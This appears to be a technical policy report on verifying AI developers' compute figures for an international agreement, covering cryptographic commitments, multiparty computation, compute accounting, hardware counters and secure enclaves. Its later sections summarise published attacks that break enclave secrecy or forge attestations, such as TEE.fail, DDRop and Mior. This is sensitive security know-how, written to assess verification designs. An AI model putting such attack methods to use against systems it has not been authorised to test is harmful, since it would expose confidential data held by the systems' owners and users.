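Multiplying the commitments adds the figures, as with Paillier encryption. If the servers publish the total and the sum of the five random numbers, anyone, even someone who ran no server, can check the total against the five commitments. If the servers check every run against the same commitments, A also cannot work out the others' total by repeating the threshold check with different false entries.

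A commitment shows that a figure has not changed since a certain date, and a range proof shows that it falls within plausible limits, but neither shows that it is true. If A commits to 250 from the start instead of its true 310, all these checks pass.

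## Whether the reported numbers are true

A can enter 250 instead of 310 because the servers have nothing to compare the figure with. Regulators who collect figures without cryptography have the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the approaches of the EU, the United States and the UK, and finds that all three rely on compute figures reported by developers and that none has an independent technical check on whether those figures are accurate or complete.

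Secret pooling makes the problem slightly worse. If A published its 250, analysts could compare it with their own estimates, and a rival who knew it was wrong could object. In secret pooling, neither sees the figure, so A has to put the evidence into the protocol along with it.

### From the chip to the report

A's figure is meant to measure the arithmetic done by some 25,000 chips, but an employee enters it. Several kinds of evidence from the steps in between could support it.

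| What happens | What could vouch for it | What that evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips do arithmetic | counters on the chip | operations performed |
| Servers exchange data | network taps | whether the traffic fits the declared work |
| The site draws power | signed power meters | roughly how hard the chips worked |
| A cloud provider sends a bill | billing records | chip-hours rented |
| A acquires chips | sales and custody records, inspections | how many chips A has, and where |
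| Employees compile the report | whistleblowers, interviews | whether insiders believe the report |

The evidence in the upper rows would be more precise, but most of the evidence in the lower rows is easier to get today. Ansari rates billing records as usable now because cloud providers already log chip-hours and chip types. But these records cover only rented machines, and only one provider at a time. Power meters are also good enough for rough checks. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, and A's 300 gigawatt-hours a year is about 230 times that rate. However, according to Ansari, no published study measures how often power-based detection of AI training raises false alarms.

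Custody records limit how many chips A can have. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaty in its *Summary* of the paper. Such visits require only permission to enter, not new technology, but they show nothing about how the chips were used.

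Network taps could help check the reported numbers. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, MIRI's Naci Cankaya proposes simple devices that copy the data passing in and out of a group of servers and send the verifier only signed hashes of it. The owner keeps the data. The verifier can later pick some hashes at random, and the owner must then bring the matching data into a sealed evaluation environment, which releases only an answer in an agreed format.

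Legal liability could also make companies report more honestly. Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose their compute through a channel that punishes misreporting, such as their financial statements. They concede that executives could still lie, but expect a chief executive who is liable for the number to have it checked internally. Liability can also work when the figure is secret, because if A signs a commitment to its 250, a court or an inspector can later order A to open it.

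### Declared and undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, separates checks on declared compute from checks on undeclared compute. For declared compute, which is whatever a party has reported, verifiers need to confirm that the models came from the work described and meet the rules. For undeclared compute, they need to establish that the known data centres did nothing beyond what their owners reported, and that no hidden data centres exist.

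A's false 250 could involve either kind. A might understate a declared run, or leave out a run or a whole site. Better meters at known sites would help with all of these except the missing site, which would have to be found through custody records and intelligence.

The paper describes six layers of verification: security features on the chip, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so verification could still work if one layer failed. But they judge that parties could probably circumvent the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The layers that depend on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many insiders know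 about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues base these judgements on the literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, not on trials.

Intelligence is usually hard to use as evidence, because an agency that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out. With MPC, B could enter its own secret estimate of A's compute, and the servers could compare it with A's report in the same kind of anomaly test they would use for electricity. A would not learn how good B's intelligence is. However, nobody could check B's estimate either, and B could enter made-up estimates to learn about A's figure. A flag from this test might therefore justify questioning A, but hardly accusing it of misreporting.

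### Compute accounting

Compute accounting does not prove that A's figure is right, but it limits how wrong the figure can be. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, verifiers check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. In symbols,

unaccounted operations ≤ (N × T − V) × r,

where N is the number of chips, T the hours in the period, V the chip-hours that verifiers have confirmed, and r the most operations a chip can perform in an hour.

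Suppose inspectors count 25,000 chips, which provide 219 million chip-hours in a year, and A reports 250 units of training. At the usual 40 per cent of peak speed, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, that training takes 174 million chip-hours, so A must explain the other 45 million. If verifiers confirm the training and accept that 40 million chip-hours went on serving customers, repairs and idling, 5 million remain. A could have hidden about 7 units in those hours at the usual speed, or about 18 at full speed, so the verifiers would know that A used at most 268 units.

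In the invented example, though, A's true figure is 310, and it spent 215 million hours on training. To defend the figure of 250, A would have to label about 42 million of those hours, nearly a fifth of the register, as something else. Verifiers could look for such entries by rerunning a random sample. If a fraction f of the register is false, the chance that k samples include at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If a fifth is false, 20 samples will include a false entry 99 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent is false, verifiers need about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of including one.

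A much lower chance of detection might still deter cheating. Cankaya borrows the idea of a "covert adversary", which wants to cheat without being caught. Such an adversary is deterred if the chance of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. A state that would lose the whole agreement over one false entry may not accept a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

The sampling arithmetic holds only if rerunning a job shows whether its entry is true. Verifiers need A's code and data to rerun its jobs, but A will release them only into a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Automatic classifiers do not need the code. Ansari cites a system that recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested classifiers against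 an operator trying to mislead them.

Even after verifiers confirm the chip-hours, A can still blame inefficient software for the work running slowly. To judge that claim, verifiers need to estimate how fast the declared work could have run on those machines, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

### Counting the operations themselves

An operation counter on the chip would make the argument about speed unnecessary. The operations are easy to calculate, because AI training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each, for example, takes about 1.1 × 10¹² operations. The hard part is producing a count that the chip's owner cannot change and the owner's rivals will believe.

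Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and power. According to Ansari, these counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware, which makes them the weakest option against a determined adversary. They may be adequate for domestic regulation, where operators mostly cooperate.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious proposal. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version in which every AI chip has a second, auditable chip called a guarantee processor, and a secure enclosure protects both. Petrie and Aarne's strongest design routes all data to and from the AI chip through the guarantee processor, so verifiers do not have to trust what the AI chip reports about its own work. The guarantee processors also communicate with each other over encrypted links, because one training run is spread over thousands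 of chips. The paper's worked example is counting operations across many chips. Ansari adds that such a design can prevent double-counting when several devices report on the same run.

Petrie and Aarne argue that, for counting alone, it is enough that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed, even if individual enclosures can be opened. This standard suits a pooled total well because a few false counters among 25,000 hardly change it.

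The main drawback is the timetable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEGs built into new chips would displace older hardware in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. Adding devices to existing chips, for instance by replacing the network card, would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip counting as needing research and cited a lack of working prototypes. It is also unknown how much speed would be lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor.

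### Entering a reading without revealing it

Whichever device takes the reading, A will not want to publish it. The Pedersen commitments that stop a party from changing its figure between runs can also tie that figure to a meter. Take a power meter at A's site that reads x = 300 gigawatt-hours:

1. A gives the meter a secret random number r. The meter computes the commitment C = uˣ · vʳ and signs C together with the site and the date.
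2. A sends the signed commitment to everyone. It then splits x and r into shares and sends each server one share of both.
3. Each server raises u to its share of x and v to its share of r, multiplies the two results, and publishes the product.
4. Everyone multiplies the published numbers together and checks that the answer is C.

Multiplying the published numbers adds the shares of x and r back together, so a reading other than the signed one would fail the check. The numbers that the servers publish are themselves commitments with random exponents, so they reveal nothing about A's electricity. (The shares have to wrap round at the same number as the exponents, which means a far larger modulus than 1009.)

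A should choose r, because a meter built by a rival might pick a number the rival knows and could use to work out x. A can also recompute C to check that the meter did not send something else instead.

If A has twelve sites, anyone can multiply the twelve signed commitments to get a commitment to the sum of the readings. A then enters only that sum, so even combining all the servers' data would not reveal how the electricity divides among the sites. The servers can now use the hidden total in an anomaly test against A's declared operations, with assurance that it matches the readings the meters signed.

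The hashes that Cankaya's taps produce do not add up in this way, so the servers would have to compute the hash of the hidden reading inside the protocol. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, needs about 22,000 AND gates, or about 700 kilobytes of garbled tables, which is still trivial for an annual report.

Even if the signature is valid, inspectors have to establish that the meter is accurate, is where it should be, and covers the whole site.

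### How much error is too much

How good the evidence must be depends on the rule it supports. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), Gloria Z, a fellow at MIRI, calculates what could be done with an undeclared 1 per cent of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 processors, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. The undeclared share would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach a total of 10²⁴ in 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it would take 290 days.

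The figure of 10²⁴ comes from an illustrative treaty by MIRI that would ban larger training runs and require monitoring of any above 10²². The missing 1 per cent would pass 10²² in little more than a day.

The five parties count in units of 10²⁴ operations. A 1 per cent error in their total of 700 is 7 units, which is too small to affect whether they have exceeded 650. Under MIRI's treaty, 7 units would be enough for seven runs at the limit. A pooled total can therefore support a ceiling on the sum if the meters and registers are accurate to within a few per cent, but a ban on individual runs of that size requires much better evidence than a total.

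Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error in a company's disclosure to about 6 per cent, even if the company is under strong pressure to cheat. They have not measured this error, and their figure applies to how a company divides its compute. If it also applied to totals, and the limit were 650, a true total of 700 would be reported as at least 658, but a true 690 could be reported as 649 and go unnoticed. To be sure of noticing every breach, the parties would have to set the alarm at 611, and then an honest total of 620 would trigger it.

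### What a true total is worth

Cankaya doubts that totals are worth much even when they are correct. Cankaya's sample treaty would restrict states to deploying approved AI systems, forbid certain uses, and require that an AI's reasoning stay readable. The total compute that went into a model gives little information about compliance with any of these rules, so Cankaya wants evidence that can identify every workload.

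The objection is right for rules like those, but it has less force against a ceiling on total compute, because the total is what the rule limits. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the usual case for such limits, which is that developers can estimate training compute before a model exists, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing proprietary details. It also acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Rivals would learn far more from evidence on every workload, but that requires taps throughout each data centre and a sealed place to examine the data. A state that refuses this might still agree to contribute one hidden number a year.

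Even if the reported numbers are true, compute may no longer track what the parties worry about. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish also expects that capabilities may grow faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger.

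The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to build dangerous systems. A reply pointed out that the figures described most, but not all, of Anthropic's 2026 models, so the strongest could have used more compute.

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a ceiling of 650 units would allow next year what 1,950 units allow today. The parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling to achieve the same restraint. They should probably also count the compute used for all research and development, rather than only the final training runs, because that total would be a better guide to the pace of progress. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and Kaplan still calls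 compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The parties could also enter operations used for the initial training on text and operations used for training a model to reason in separate slots. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* warns that adding them together can understate a model's abilities, because reasoning training has yielded far more per operation than the initial training.

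Kaplan's remark about public estimates also supports pooling. If outsiders have been overestimating one of the best-known AI companies, rival states may be overestimating each other too, and racing to match compute that does not exist. A true total would correct that, even if it gave little information about any one model.

A total can also trigger inspections. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of technical error or malice. He cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. For the five parties, a total above 650 could trigger a check of the chip registers at every party's sites, so that no party would be singled out before there is evidence against it.

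A total below the ceiling is riskier to act on, because it may reassure everyone when a party has lied. The servers could reduce this risk by also publishing the share of the total that agrees with signed meter readings, rounded to the nearest tenth so that it reveals little about any one party. A total of 640 is somewhat reassuring if meters back nine tenths of it, but if they back only three tenths, most of the total rests on the five parties' unverified reports.

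## How an enclave computes a pooled statistic

With an enclave, the five parties can submit their full figures instead of splitting them into secret shares. One processor briefly holds all five figures in readable form, adds them as any program would, and sends out the total. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it loaded into the enclave. This statement is useful only if the parties have already agreed on what the program should do.

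### A program short enough to read

For the threshold check, the core of the program could be little more than this:

```
parties: A, B, C, D, E, with a public key for each
year: 2027
ceiling: 650

wait for one signed figure from each party
if any figure is missing, below 0 or above 511, stop
add up the five figures
answer "above" if the sum exceeds the ceiling, otherwise "not above"
sign the answer, send it to all five parties, erase everything
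```

The line that rejects figures outside 0 to 511 replaces the range proof that MPC needs, and the p% rule would take only a few more lines. The full program would also need code for encryption, signatures and network messages. That might come to a few thousand lines, which a small team from each party can read in full.

The parties review source code, but the chip runs a compiled file, so they need to know that the file came from the source they reviewed. The surest way is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets the same file. Each party then computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If A secretly adds a line that saves B's figure, A's file will have a different hash from everyone else's.

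Compilers often insert dates or folder names into their output, so two untampered builds of the same source may differ. To avoid this, the parties have to use exactly the same version of every tool and library. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual, and that many developers instead rely on a trusted build service, such as GitHub Actions, to certify which source a file came from. Microsoft owns GitHub and has its own compute figures to protect, so rival states would have good reason to insist on building the file themselves.

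### Inside the processor

On an ordinary server, the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, can read any program's memory. With memory isolation, the processor checks every attempt to access the enclave's memory and blocks any from outside the enclave, including those from the operating system and hypervisor.

Even with isolation, someone could copy the enclave's data on its way to memory, because most memory sits on separate chips. The processor therefore encrypts whatever it writes to the enclave's memory, using a key that it generates and that no software can read. The host can still see which memory addresses the program uses. Those addresses can reveal secrets in a complicated program, but a program that adds five numbers reads the same five addresses in the same order, whatever the numbers are.

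Measurement records what the chip has loaded. The chip hashes each component c before running it and updates a protected register M by the rule

M ← H(M, H(c)),

where H is a hash function. Changing, omitting or reordering any component gives a different final value, and no later component can restore the expected one. The parties can calculate this value in advance from their own builds.

An attestation is a report that contains the measurement, the version of the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and a small amount of data supplied by the program, all signed with a key unique to the chip. The chip maker certifies that key through a chain of one or more certificates that leads back to the maker's root key. Without the chain, a party would know only that some key had signed the report. Intel runs online services that supply the certificates and other data for these checks, according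 to its *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands*. Whoever controls the root key could also certify a chip that doesn't exist, so the parties have to trust the maker.

### From attestation to answer

Suppose a research institute hosts the machine. A run would go like this:

1. The institute starts the enclave, and the chip loads and measures the program.
2. Each party sends the enclave a fresh random number.
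3. The program generates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs an attestation that covers the measurement, the new public key and the five random numbers.
4. Each party checks the certificates, compares the measurement with its own build, and looks for its own random number.
5. A encrypts its 310 with the enclave's public key, signs the message and sends it. The other four do the same.
6. The program decrypts the figures, gets 700, and sends out a signed answer of "above".
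7. The program erases the figures and its private key.

The order matters because a figure sent before step 4 might go to any program. The institute passes on every message but can't read the figures, since the private key never leaves the enclave. Each run uses a new key, so the institute can't save the encrypted figures and feed them into another run. To repeat the threshold check with different false entries, A would need the other four to send their figures again each time.

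As with Paillier encryption, A's message contains the whole figure, so anyone who records it can read the figure if they later break the encryption. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the weaknesses of a large enclave system, because future quantum computers might break today's encryption. Intel is working on encryption for its enclaves that should withstand such computers, according to the Russian news report *Конец эпохи SGX* (Antipov, 2026).

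### One program or a whole operating system

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), on the market since 2015, protect a single program or part of one. The operating system stays outside the protected area, so the parties don't need to trust or review it. Intel calls this the "smallest trust boundary" in confidential computing. But developers have to adapt their software to SGX, which is a lot of work for a large application.

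A confidential virtual machine protects an entire operating system and everything that runs on it. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Cloud companies like them because existing software runs in these machines with few changes. Antipov lists Microsoft, Google and IBM among the providers that offer TDX, along with China's Alibaba Cloud and Volcano. But the measurement must also cover the operating system. Linux, the usual choice, has tens of millions of lines of source code, and even a version cut down to the essentials is far more than a treaty team could read.

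Graphics processors have enclaves too, because large AI models don't run well on anything else. Nvidia's H100 has its own chip key and certificate chain, and it exchanges encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Computing a pooled total doesn't require a graphics processor, since any server processor can add five numbers. Leaving it out means the participants don't have to trust a second chip maker or a large amount of driver software.

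Intel is phasing out SGX, which looks like the natural fit for such a small program. In October 2026 the company announced that its coming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to support SGX and that it will concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s, so a ten-year agreement that started in 2028 would probably last longer than the security updates. Antipov warns that organisations that use SGX to verify specific software will have to rethink their designs, though Intel has published guidance on moving to TDX.

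TDX also depends on SGX, which Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023) at IBM Research count among its building blocks. TDX has used an SGX enclave to sign its attestations. Intel will need another way to sign them on later chips, and the parties would have to review that method as well.

The parties could still keep a TDX or SEV-SNP design small. Gloria Z recommends including only the operating system's core, a start-up program and the application, with no remote login or tools for installing software. Ideally there would be no operating system. Gloria Z points out that AI models need one for the graphics driver, but a pooled total needs no graphics processor, so the parties could write a program that runs directly in the virtual machine, with just enough extra code to start up and handle network messages. That would take more engineering than an SGX program and produce more code to review, but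 far less code than Linux.

### Speed

An enclave runs ordinary machine instructions on readable numbers, so it avoids most of the work that makes MPC slow. The table compares the MPC timings from earlier sections with rough estimates for the same arithmetic on one modern processor core.

| Task | MPC, measured | Ordinary processor, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 21 statistics from 25 parties | under 1.6 s | under 1 microsecond |
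| 10,000 comparisons of 64-digit binary numbers | 0.75 to 49 s | about 10 microseconds |
| Multiplying 100,000 pairs of numbers and adding the products | 0.08 to 170 s | about 0.1 milliseconds |

The estimates leave out the enclave's slowdown, which varies with the chip and the task. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues cite a figure of under 5 per cent for graphics-processor enclaves in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, but they did not measure it. Even with a tenfold slowdown, the enclave would still be much faster in every row. Starting the machine and checking the attestation would take much longer than the arithmetic.

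The difference matters mainly for complicated questions. An enclave can match millions of chip serial numbers, or run an anomaly test with many conditions, using ordinary code, whereas MPC needs a special protocol or a lot of traffic between servers. As long as the chip's protection holds, the enclave's program also needs no tags to protect its arithmetic from a dishonest host.

### What a valid attestation leaves out

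Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it works correctly. Suppose the agreed program rejects any figure above 511 and sends everyone an error message that includes the rejected figure. All five fingerprints would match and the attestation would be valid, but the program would reveal the figure of the first party to exceed the limit. Only careful review and testing can catch such a mistake.

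The best evidence about the other gaps comes from WhatsApp. Its owner, Meta, built Private Processing, which uses AI to summarise users' messages inside SEV-SNP virtual machines and Nvidia graphics processors so that Meta's staff can't read them. Before launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. Six consultants with full access to the source code spent a total of 12 working weeks on the review in February 2025 and found 28 issues, eight of high severity.

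Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that one of the eight flaws arose because the system loaded a settings file after the chip had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have added a setting that made the machine load malicious code at start-up, for instance to copy every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now restricts which characters the settings may contain and rejects dangerous settings.

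A compute agreement could easily run into the same problem if it kept the ceiling and the list of parties in a settings file that the measurement didn't cover. The parties might want such a file so that they could change either one without approving a new program. But the host could then reduce the list to A alone and the ceiling to 300, and the "pooled" answer would show whether A had used more than 300. The invented program above avoids this by including the parties, the year and the ceiling in the measured code.

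The reviewers found a similar gap in the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, but the measurement did not cover them. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with permission to read and write protected memory, and the operating system would have granted it access. Meta wrote new start-up software that checks the tables, so any tampering now changes the measurement.

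Another high-severity finding was that WhatsApp's app checked whether the chip's firmware had recent enough security updates by using the version number that the firmware itself reported. Compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. The app now compares that number with a certificate signed by AMD.

At the time of the review, attestations also contained no random number from the user's device and no date. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have copied its attestation and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and shown users the same attestation indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random number from each connection in the attestation, which is the purpose of step 2 in the run above.

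If the enclave signs only the words "not above", the host could also present last year's answer as this year's. The program should therefore sign the answer together with the year and the parties' five random numbers.

Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, including six of the eight most serious, and partly resolved four. The other eight were low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits concludes that the issues were mistakes in building and deploying the system rather than fundamental flaws in enclaves, but expects other projects to repeat them.

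A program that computes a pooled total would be less exposed. Three of the eight high-severity findings involved hardware tables, unchecked graphics processors, and settings that can load extra code. A bare SGX program that adds five numbers would have none of these. A small program is also much easier to build reproducibly. Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's virtual machines from public source code, so the public had no easy way to verify the system from end to end. Even with a small program, the parties would still have to check firmware versions and reject old attestations.

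Attestation also doesn't guarantee that the participants receive the answer. The host controls the power supply and the network, so if A hosts the machine, it could receive its own copy of the answer and then block the copies meant for the other four. A neutral host that can't read the answer has less reason to block it.

### Agreeing on the code

In a pilot, OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested whether organisations can agree on a program for an enclave. The task was to evaluate an AI model when the developer doesn't want to hand over the model and the institute doesn't want to reveal its test questions.

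Each organisation put its confidential material on its own server, together with a made-up version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the made-up versions. Both organisations then reviewed the code and the rules on how it could use the data and who would receive the results, and signed their approval. Their servers then sent the real material in encrypted form to an enclave, an SEV-SNP virtual machine with an H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

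The test used no secret material. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the people involved spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code.

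Trask and colleagues treat those 27 minutes as the main thing to improve. Participants found there was too much technical detail, and some wanted a simple sign like the padlock in a web browser. Such a sign would suit organisations that already trust each other. Rival states would want the detail, and would probably spend months on the review even though their program could be much shorter. They could at least reuse most of the review, since next year's program might differ only in the year.

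The pilot is good evidence that two friendly organisations can approve a joint program quickly, but it provides little evidence about hostile ones, because nobody tried to put anything harmful in the code. The participants also relied on Microsoft and Nvidia to check the attestations, although the design lets anyone run a service to check them.

Security updates would sometimes reopen the agreement. Gloria Z argues that once a chip maker fixes a firmware flaw, everyone should immediately treat machines running the old version as insecure. If the fix changes the measured software, all five parties have to build, review and approve it again. A party that expects the total to exceed the ceiling could delay its review, and the other four would have to either wait or run a version with a known flaw. The treaty could set a deadline for approving updates and treat an unexplained delay like an unexplained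 stop in MPC.

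## Trust in the chip maker and in whoever holds the machine

Before B sends its 240 to the enclave, it checks the chip's signature, the certificates and the program's fingerprint. B must also trust two parties it can't check. They are the chip's maker, whose certificate is the only reason to believe the signature, and whoever physically holds the machine. If A has enough influence over either, A can still read the 240 even when every check succeeds.

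A broken enclave would also do more damage than a single dishonest MPC server, which holds only meaningless shares. Whoever broke the enclave would see all five figures and could make it output 645 instead of 700.

### What a root key can vouch for

Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid attestations for any program without having the chip. That includes the maker, a thief who stole the maker's root key, and a government that demanded it. An ordinary computer could then collect the five figures, save them and send back the correct total without the parties noticing.

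The forger would also have to control the host or the network to make the parties connect to the false machine. This requirement would stop most criminals, but probably not an intelligence agency.

A maker also writes and signs its chips' firmware, so it could send one customer a version with a hidden weakness. It usually generates the keys inside its chips and could have kept copies. Outsiders can't rule out either possibility, because makers keep most of their designs and factories secret.

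Even an honest maker can make mistakes in checking signatures. AMD fixed a flaw in how its processors checked the signature on microcode, the built-in code that carries out a processor's instructions. The flaw let an administrator load malicious microcode and break the protection of SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines.

There is no public case of a maker abusing an enclave's root key. But governments have secretly controlled makers of security equipment. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged many of the machines so they could read the buyers' messages, and the public learned the full story only in 2020.

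### Cloud customers and rival states

Chip makers designed server enclaves for cloud computing. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an enclave as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. When a hospital rents an Intel-based machine from Microsoft, these are Microsoft, Intel and the hospital, which have different interests. Microsoft would lose customers if it were caught spying on them. The most likely attacker is a rogue employee, and Microsoft's cameras and locked cages help keep that person out.

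When the parties are states, one government may control two of the three. Suppose state A has a chip industry and hosts the machine. Its government could order the chip maker and the host to cooperate and keep quiet, and the guards at the data centre would be working for the attacker. Gloria Z adds that a government attacker may have had access to the building in advance and has far greater resources for intelligence work than a dishonest cloud company.

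The hospital can also sue Microsoft or move to another provider. B has no court where it could sue A, and may never learn that A read its figure.

### American chips and Chinese chips

Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose enclaves most cloud companies use, all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel. The stake came without a board seat, but that is unlikely to reassure Beijing. The Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body, had called for a security review of Intel's products in 2024. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably can't rely only on chip makers from one country.

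Using a Chinese cloud company does not solve this. Alibaba Cloud's TDX machines run on Intel chips, and Intel's root key is used to authenticate those chips wherever they are.

China also has its own enclaves. Huawei's Kunpeng server processors use TrustZone, a design from the British company Arm that divides a processor into a normal part and a secure part. Huawei supplies the operating system for the secure part. Hygon, another Chinese maker, has its own root key and sells server processors that encrypt each virtual machine's memory with Chinese national ciphers.

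American officials would trust these chips no more than Chinese officials trust Intel's. The United States has restricted exports to both companies since 2019, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Outside researchers have published far fewer attacks on Chinese enclaves than on Intel's and AMD's, but probably because fewer people have looked, so the lower number is weak evidence of their security.

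A Chinese chip may derive from an American design. Hygon's processors, for example, descend from AMD's first Zen generation, which AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016, so Hygon's and AMD's chips may share some old flaws.

### What researchers have broken

Academic researchers have broken enclaves on server processors several times since 2025. In the table, losing secrecy means an attacker could read protected data, and losing attestation means an attacker could pass off another program as the approved one.

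| Attack | Made public | Access needed | Equipment | What failed | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | physical | about $1,000 | attestation on Intel SGX | out of scope |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | limited physical | under $50 | secrecy on Intel SGX, attestation on AMD SEV-SNP | out of scope |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | physical | under $1,000 | secrecy and attestation on Intel SGX and TDX, secrecy on AMD SEV-SNP | out of scope |
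| Fabricked | April 2026 | software only | none | secrecy and attestation on AMD SEV-SNP | fixed |
| DDRop | September 2026 | one brief visit | $159 | secrecy and attestation on Intel TDX | told in advance |
| Mior | November 2026 | software, including the BIOS | a plug-in card | secrecy and attestation on AMD SEV-SNP | fixes under way |

The cost figures for the first two come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used second-hand parts that hobbyists can buy, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They took a signing key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date.

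A government could easily have paid the $170,000, so the lower price matters less to a treaty than the kind of access an attacker needs. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say in *DDRop* that someone can install their device in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software. The attacker must already control the server's software, as a host does. They suggest that an attacker could get physical access through a data-centre insider, tampering during delivery, or compulsion by a government.

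On TDX, DDRop made an attacker's own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. It also read another machine's memory without leaving a sign. The memory read works only in TDX's default mode, so the five parties could insist on the stronger optional mode. That would not help much, because the forged attestation works in both modes and would be enough to get B to send its 240. DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

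*Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, shows that an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the computer) can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. The attack doesn't require tampering with the memory hardware. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), reading and changing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, and thinks the previous two generations may also be affected.

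### Attacks the makers never promised to stop

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says that the company plans no fix. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and Arm all gave the same answer about Battering RAM.

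Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to address. The makers have a case, since they published these limits before the attacks, and a customer that trusts its cloud provider's physical security loses little. Chuang and colleagues see the real problem in applications that use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator. A compute agreement would be one of these applications, and by their own account, none of the makers sells protection for an enclave in a rival's building.

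Intel's older enclaves on personal computers protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server versions protect up to a terabyte, but to reach that size the makers dropped the checks that memory has not been altered or replaced with an old copy. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, so today's chips will stay exposed.

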